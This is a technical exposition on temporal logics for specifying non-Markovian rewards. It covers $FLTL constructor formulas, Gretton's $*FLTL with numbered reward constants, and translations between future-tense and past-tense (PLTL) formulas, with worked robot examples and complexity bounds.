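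Star-free behaviours can be described without ¬$. Each has an automaton that never cycles through several modes when a stretch of states is repeated. The aim is to express requirements of the form "f is true after every stretch that takes the automaton from mode q to mode r". These requirements describe the whole behaviour when f is "if this state completes a rewarded history, then $".

- **The simple case.** If no state ever changes the mode, the requirement is just □f when q and r are the same, and ⊤ otherwise.
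- **The general case.** Choose a state c that changes some mode. It cannot merely shuffle the modes, since repeating it would then count, so it must lead two different modes to the same one. Cut the sequence after every visit to c. Within each piece, fewer kinds of state occur. From one cut to the next, the automaton can only be in the modes that c leads to, which are fewer than before. Both kinds of requirement are therefore simpler than the original.

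Repeating these cuts eventually leads to the simple case. The pieces can then be recombined using only "and", "or", "next" and weak until, without negating f. Starting the construction from $ gives a $FLTL formula that requires reward at the end of every history in the behaviour and requires nothing else, so it is reward-normal. $FLTL and PLTL therefore describe the same behaviours. The formulas from this construction can be enormous, so it remains doubtful that a practical translation exists.

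### What the constructors leave out

Gretton's narrower version of $FLTL contains only constructor formulas. These never count, because three of the four operations that build them (delay, condition and union) repeat nothing, and the fourth, loop, repeats only single states. Every constructor formula therefore describes a finite list of patterns, in which each item is either one state of a given kind or any number of states of a given kind. For example, □(c → ○□(p → $)), which rewards every delivery after the first request, has a single pattern: any number of states, a state with c, any number of states, a state with p.

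Some state in a long enough history must match an "any number" item. Repeating that state once gives another history that fits the pattern, so it is rewarded too.

Suppose a robot patrols two rooms and should earn a reward at every stage as long as it has changed rooms at every step. Let p mean "the robot is in the first room". The rewarded histories are those in which p has strictly alternated between true and false since the start. Such histories exist at every length, and doubling any state in one of them breaks the alternation, so no constructor formula can describe this reward.

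It is easy to describe in PLTL, as ¬(⊤ S ((p ∧ ⊖p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ⊖¬p))), "p has never had the same value twice in a row". The full $FLTL grammar also has a short formula for it:

$ ∧ (○$ U ((p ∧ ○p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ○¬p)))

The right side of U is true at a stage if p has the same value at that stage and the next. At each stage before that happens, the formula requires a reward at the next stage. So if p has alternated up to stage k + 1, the formula requires a reward at stage k + 1, and the history up to that stage is enough to show it. The formula requires nothing else, so it is reward-normal.

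Progression also handles this formula correctly, although it makes rewards depend on future-tense expressions, which is advised against. Let A be the part in brackets after the first ∧. At stage 0 a reward is due, and if p is true there, the formula for stage 1 is p ∨ ($ ∧ A). If p is false at stage 1, the first pass gives ⊥, so the agent receives its reward and the formula becomes ¬p ∨ ($ ∧ A). If p is true at stage 1, the formula becomes ⊤ and there are no more rewards.

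A modeller who wants to keep to constructor formulas can use a negative number. The following specification pays 1 at every stage and takes it back from the first repetition onward:

{ □$ : 1, □(p → ○(p → □$)) ∧ □(¬p → ○(¬p → □$)) : −1 }

Constructor formulas cannot describe the alternating histories, but they can describe all the others, and adding the rewards does the subtraction.

### Several reward constants

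To go beyond star-free languages, Gretton extended the logic to $\*FLTL, which has numbered constants $0, $1, $2 and so on, each with its own behaviour. One constant brings the reward, and the others mark progress.

A formula with several reward constants needs a rule for which behaviours to keep small. Gretton minimises them in order. The behaviour of $0 is the intersection of all the possibilities for it, the behaviour of $1 is as small as it can be given that choice, and so on. This resolves the kind of choice that made $ ∨ ○$ unsuitable as a reward formula. For instance, □($0 ∨ $1) requires $0 or $1 at every stage. Minimising $0 first means that $1 marks exactly the histories that $0 does not.

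Gretton gives rules for single states, union, intersection, complement, concatenation and repetition ("star"). The repetition rule makes it possible to reward the robot for the closed door. Leaving out a redundant copy of one part, the formula is

(p → $0) ∧ □($0 → ○(p → $1)) ∧ □($1 → ($2 ∧ ○(p → $0)))

A first stage with p gets the mark $0. If p is true at the next stage, that stage gets $1, which also brings $2 and starts the pattern again. The modeller attaches the number 1 to $2. Here is what happens if the robot closes the door for four stages, lets it open and closes it again:

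| Stage | p | Open condition on arrival | Marks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | p → $0 | $0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | p → $1 | $1, $2 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | p → $0 | $0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | p → $1 | $1, $2 | 1 |
| 4 | no | p → $0 | none | 0 |
| 5 | yes | none | none | 0 |

The two "always" parts remain in the formula. The open condition switches between p → $0 and p → $1, which provides the one bit needed to tell odd from even.

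Progression works out the marks in order. For each constant, it sets that constant to false, all higher ones to true and the lower ones to the values it has already found. If the formula becomes ⊥, the mark is due. At stage 1, for example, the formula does not become ⊥ with $0 false, so there is no mark $0. With $1 false, it becomes ⊥ because p → $1 fails, so $1 is due. The same check then gives $2. Gretton says that a step takes time proportional to the length of the formula, as in the ordinary logic, because each condition has a fixed length and the program can rewrite it separately. However, the number of different formulas that can arise, and so the number of expanded states, may still be exponential.

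Gretton proved that $\*FLTL can express every regular language. The rules for single states, union, concatenation and repetition are correct and sufficient for this. The complement rule can go wrong inside a concatenation, because all copies of a formula share the same constants. Suppose a rewarded history should have a first part of one or two states and a second part that is anything except a single state. A history of three states qualifies, as one state followed by two. But the rules start one copy of the second part at stage 1 and another at stage 2, and each copy marks its own first state as "a single state". At stage 2 the later copy's mark hides that the earlier copy already has two states, so no reward is given. The intersection rule can mix up copies similarly. Both rules are safe on the outside of a formula.

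### From constructor formulas to the past tense

Thiébaux and colleagues say there is no simple general way to translate between the tenses, but there is one for constructor formulas. It works by tracking the stages at which a copy of each part of the formula starts. The whole formula starts only at stage 0, which PLTL expresses as ¬⊖⊤. If A is the past-tense formula for "a copy of this part starts now", the next table gives the corresponding formula for the part inside it.

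| Part | Its inner part f starts when |
|---|---|
| ○f | ⊖A |
| m → f | A ∧ m |
| f U m | ¬m S (A ∧ ¬m) |
| f ∧ g | A (and the same for g) |

Working inwards from the whole formula to each $ gives the condition under which that $ requires a reward. The PLTL formula joins these conditions with "or".

For example, the constructor formula for the first time p is true is (p → $) ∧ (○(p → $) U p). The first $ gives ¬⊖⊤ ∧ p, "this is stage 0 and p is true". For the second $, the loop gives ¬p S (¬⊖⊤ ∧ ¬p), the delay puts ⊖ in front, and the condition adds p:

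p ∧ ⊖(¬p S (¬⊖⊤ ∧ ¬p))

This means that p is true now and was false at every earlier stage, and that there was at least one earlier stage. Similarly, □(q → ($ U ¬p)) simplifies to p S (q ∧ p). The difference from p S q is small and easy to miss by hand, but a program can find it.

Each step uses A only once, so the condition for one $ is never much longer than the original formula. The length of the whole translation is at most roughly the square of the original length, so past-tense formulas never have to be exponentially longer than constructor formulas.

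The reverse is not true, even when a constructor formula exists. Suppose a room has n yes-or-no features p₁, …, pₙ, and the robot earns a reward whenever the room looks just as it did at the last request c. In PLTL, this is

¬c ∧ (⊤ S c) ∧ (p₁ ↔ (¬c S (c ∧ p₁))) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ (¬c S (c ∧ pₙ)))

Here ↔ means "has the same truth value as". The length of the formula grows in proportion to n.

A constructor formula for the same reward needs at least 2ⁿ different parts. After a request, the remaining formula is always a conjunction of parts of the original, each with its own rewards. For every possible arrangement of the room, one of these parts must reward the robot for restoring it. No part can be used for two arrangements, because it would reward the robot for restoring the wrong one. With ten features, the constructor formula has at least 1,024 parts, while the past-tense formula has ten similar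 conditions and two short ones.

Whichever tense the modeller uses, the planner must keep track of what the room looked like at the last request, which can require 2ⁿ versions of a state. The shorter formula therefore does not make planning easier here.

### Translating other future-tense formulas

Future-tense formulas outside the constructor grammar are harder to translate. The best general method that Artale and colleagues know for formulas without "eventually" first builds an automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. It then breaks the automaton down into a chain of very simple ones, which can increase the size exponentially again, and turns each simple automaton into a past-tense formula. The result can be triply exponential, although the best proven lower bound is a single exponential. Artale and colleagues know of no program that carries out the whole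 method.

Their 2026 algorithm is for two smaller fragments, formulas with only "next" and "eventually" and formulas with only "next" and "always". It takes a single exponential at worst, and they show that no algorithm can do better in general. Treating $ as an ordinary proposition makes it apply to many reward formulas, including some that are not in constructor form. A simplified version of the steps for □((p ∧ ○○q) → ○○$) is:

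1. Negate the formula, which gives "at some stage, p is true, and two stages later q is true and there is no reward", or ◇(p ∧ ○○q ∧ ○○¬$).
2. Move everything to the latest stage involved and refer back to the earlier ones: ◇(⊖⊖p ∧ q ∧ ¬$).
3. Negate again: □((⊖⊖p ∧ q) → $).

The past-tense reward formula is therefore q ∧ ⊖⊖p. Formulas that mix "and" with "or" cause the exponential growth, because the algorithm first separates all the alternatives.

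The algorithm does not cover the reward for the first time p is true, which requires U. Artale and colleagues report that a property in the "next" and "eventually" fragment depends on a limited number of positions in a sequence, and that inserting a state anywhere else preserves it. Failing to reward the first p, the negation of this rule, is not such a property. If the first p comes very late and is not rewarded, inserting an earlier p with a reward makes the sequence satisfy the rule. So no formula with only "next" and "always" can state this rule.

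### Automata and relative length

The size of the automaton for a formula matters because each mode may add another version of every state in the original process. For formulas on finite sequences, Aminof and colleagues report that a past-tense formula of length n leads to an automaton with at most exponentially many modes, while an LTLf formula can require doubly exponentially many.

The difference comes from what the automaton has to store. For a past-tense formula, it only needs to record which parts of the formula are true of the history so far, and n parts allow at most 2ⁿ combinations. A future-tense formula can leave several alternatives open, each with its own set of conditions on later states, so the automaton has to track a set of sets. In a constructor formula, the current state settles every "or" immediately, so only one set of conditions remains and the bound is 2ⁿ again. For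 $FLTL in general, the known bound is still doubly exponential.

Aminof and colleagues also describe a compact automaton for past-tense formulas, which stores its mode as a list of bits and takes linear time to build. The 1997 structured planning method uses the same idea by adding a variable for each temporal part of a reward formula.

Past-tense formulas are not shorter in general. Both Aminof and colleagues and Artale and colleagues report that LTLf and PLTL describe the same sets of finite sequences, and that translating in either direction can make a formula exponentially longer. An earlier preprint of the first paper, *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), gives an indirect argument for one direction, using logics that extend LTLf and PLTL to infinite sequences. The argument is based on synthesis, which means finding a strategy that makes a formula true whatever the environment does. Synthesis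 takes at most exponential time for the past-tense logic but can take doubly exponential time for future-tense formulas. If every future-tense formula had a past-tense equivalent of similar length, a program could find it by trying all formulas up to that length, and then solve the synthesis problem in exponential time. So the past-tense equivalents of some future-tense formulas must all be much longer.

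Artale and colleagues describe a more direct proof for the smaller fragments. It uses a system of rules in which a proof with k steps corresponds to a formula of length k that is true of one set of sequences and false of another. For one family of properties, a short future-tense formula exists, but every proof in this system needs at least 2ⁿ steps. The result covers only past-tense formulas without "since".

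These lower bounds are for formulas without $, so they do not automatically apply to rewards. For constructor formulas, the translation through starting stages rules out an exponential advantage for the future tense, and the room example shows that the past tense can be exponentially shorter. A reward-normal formula outside the constructor grammar might still be exponentially shorter than any past-tense equivalent, because it can take several stages to determine which side of its "or" holds. Neither the synthesis argument nor the proof system settles whether such a formula exists.
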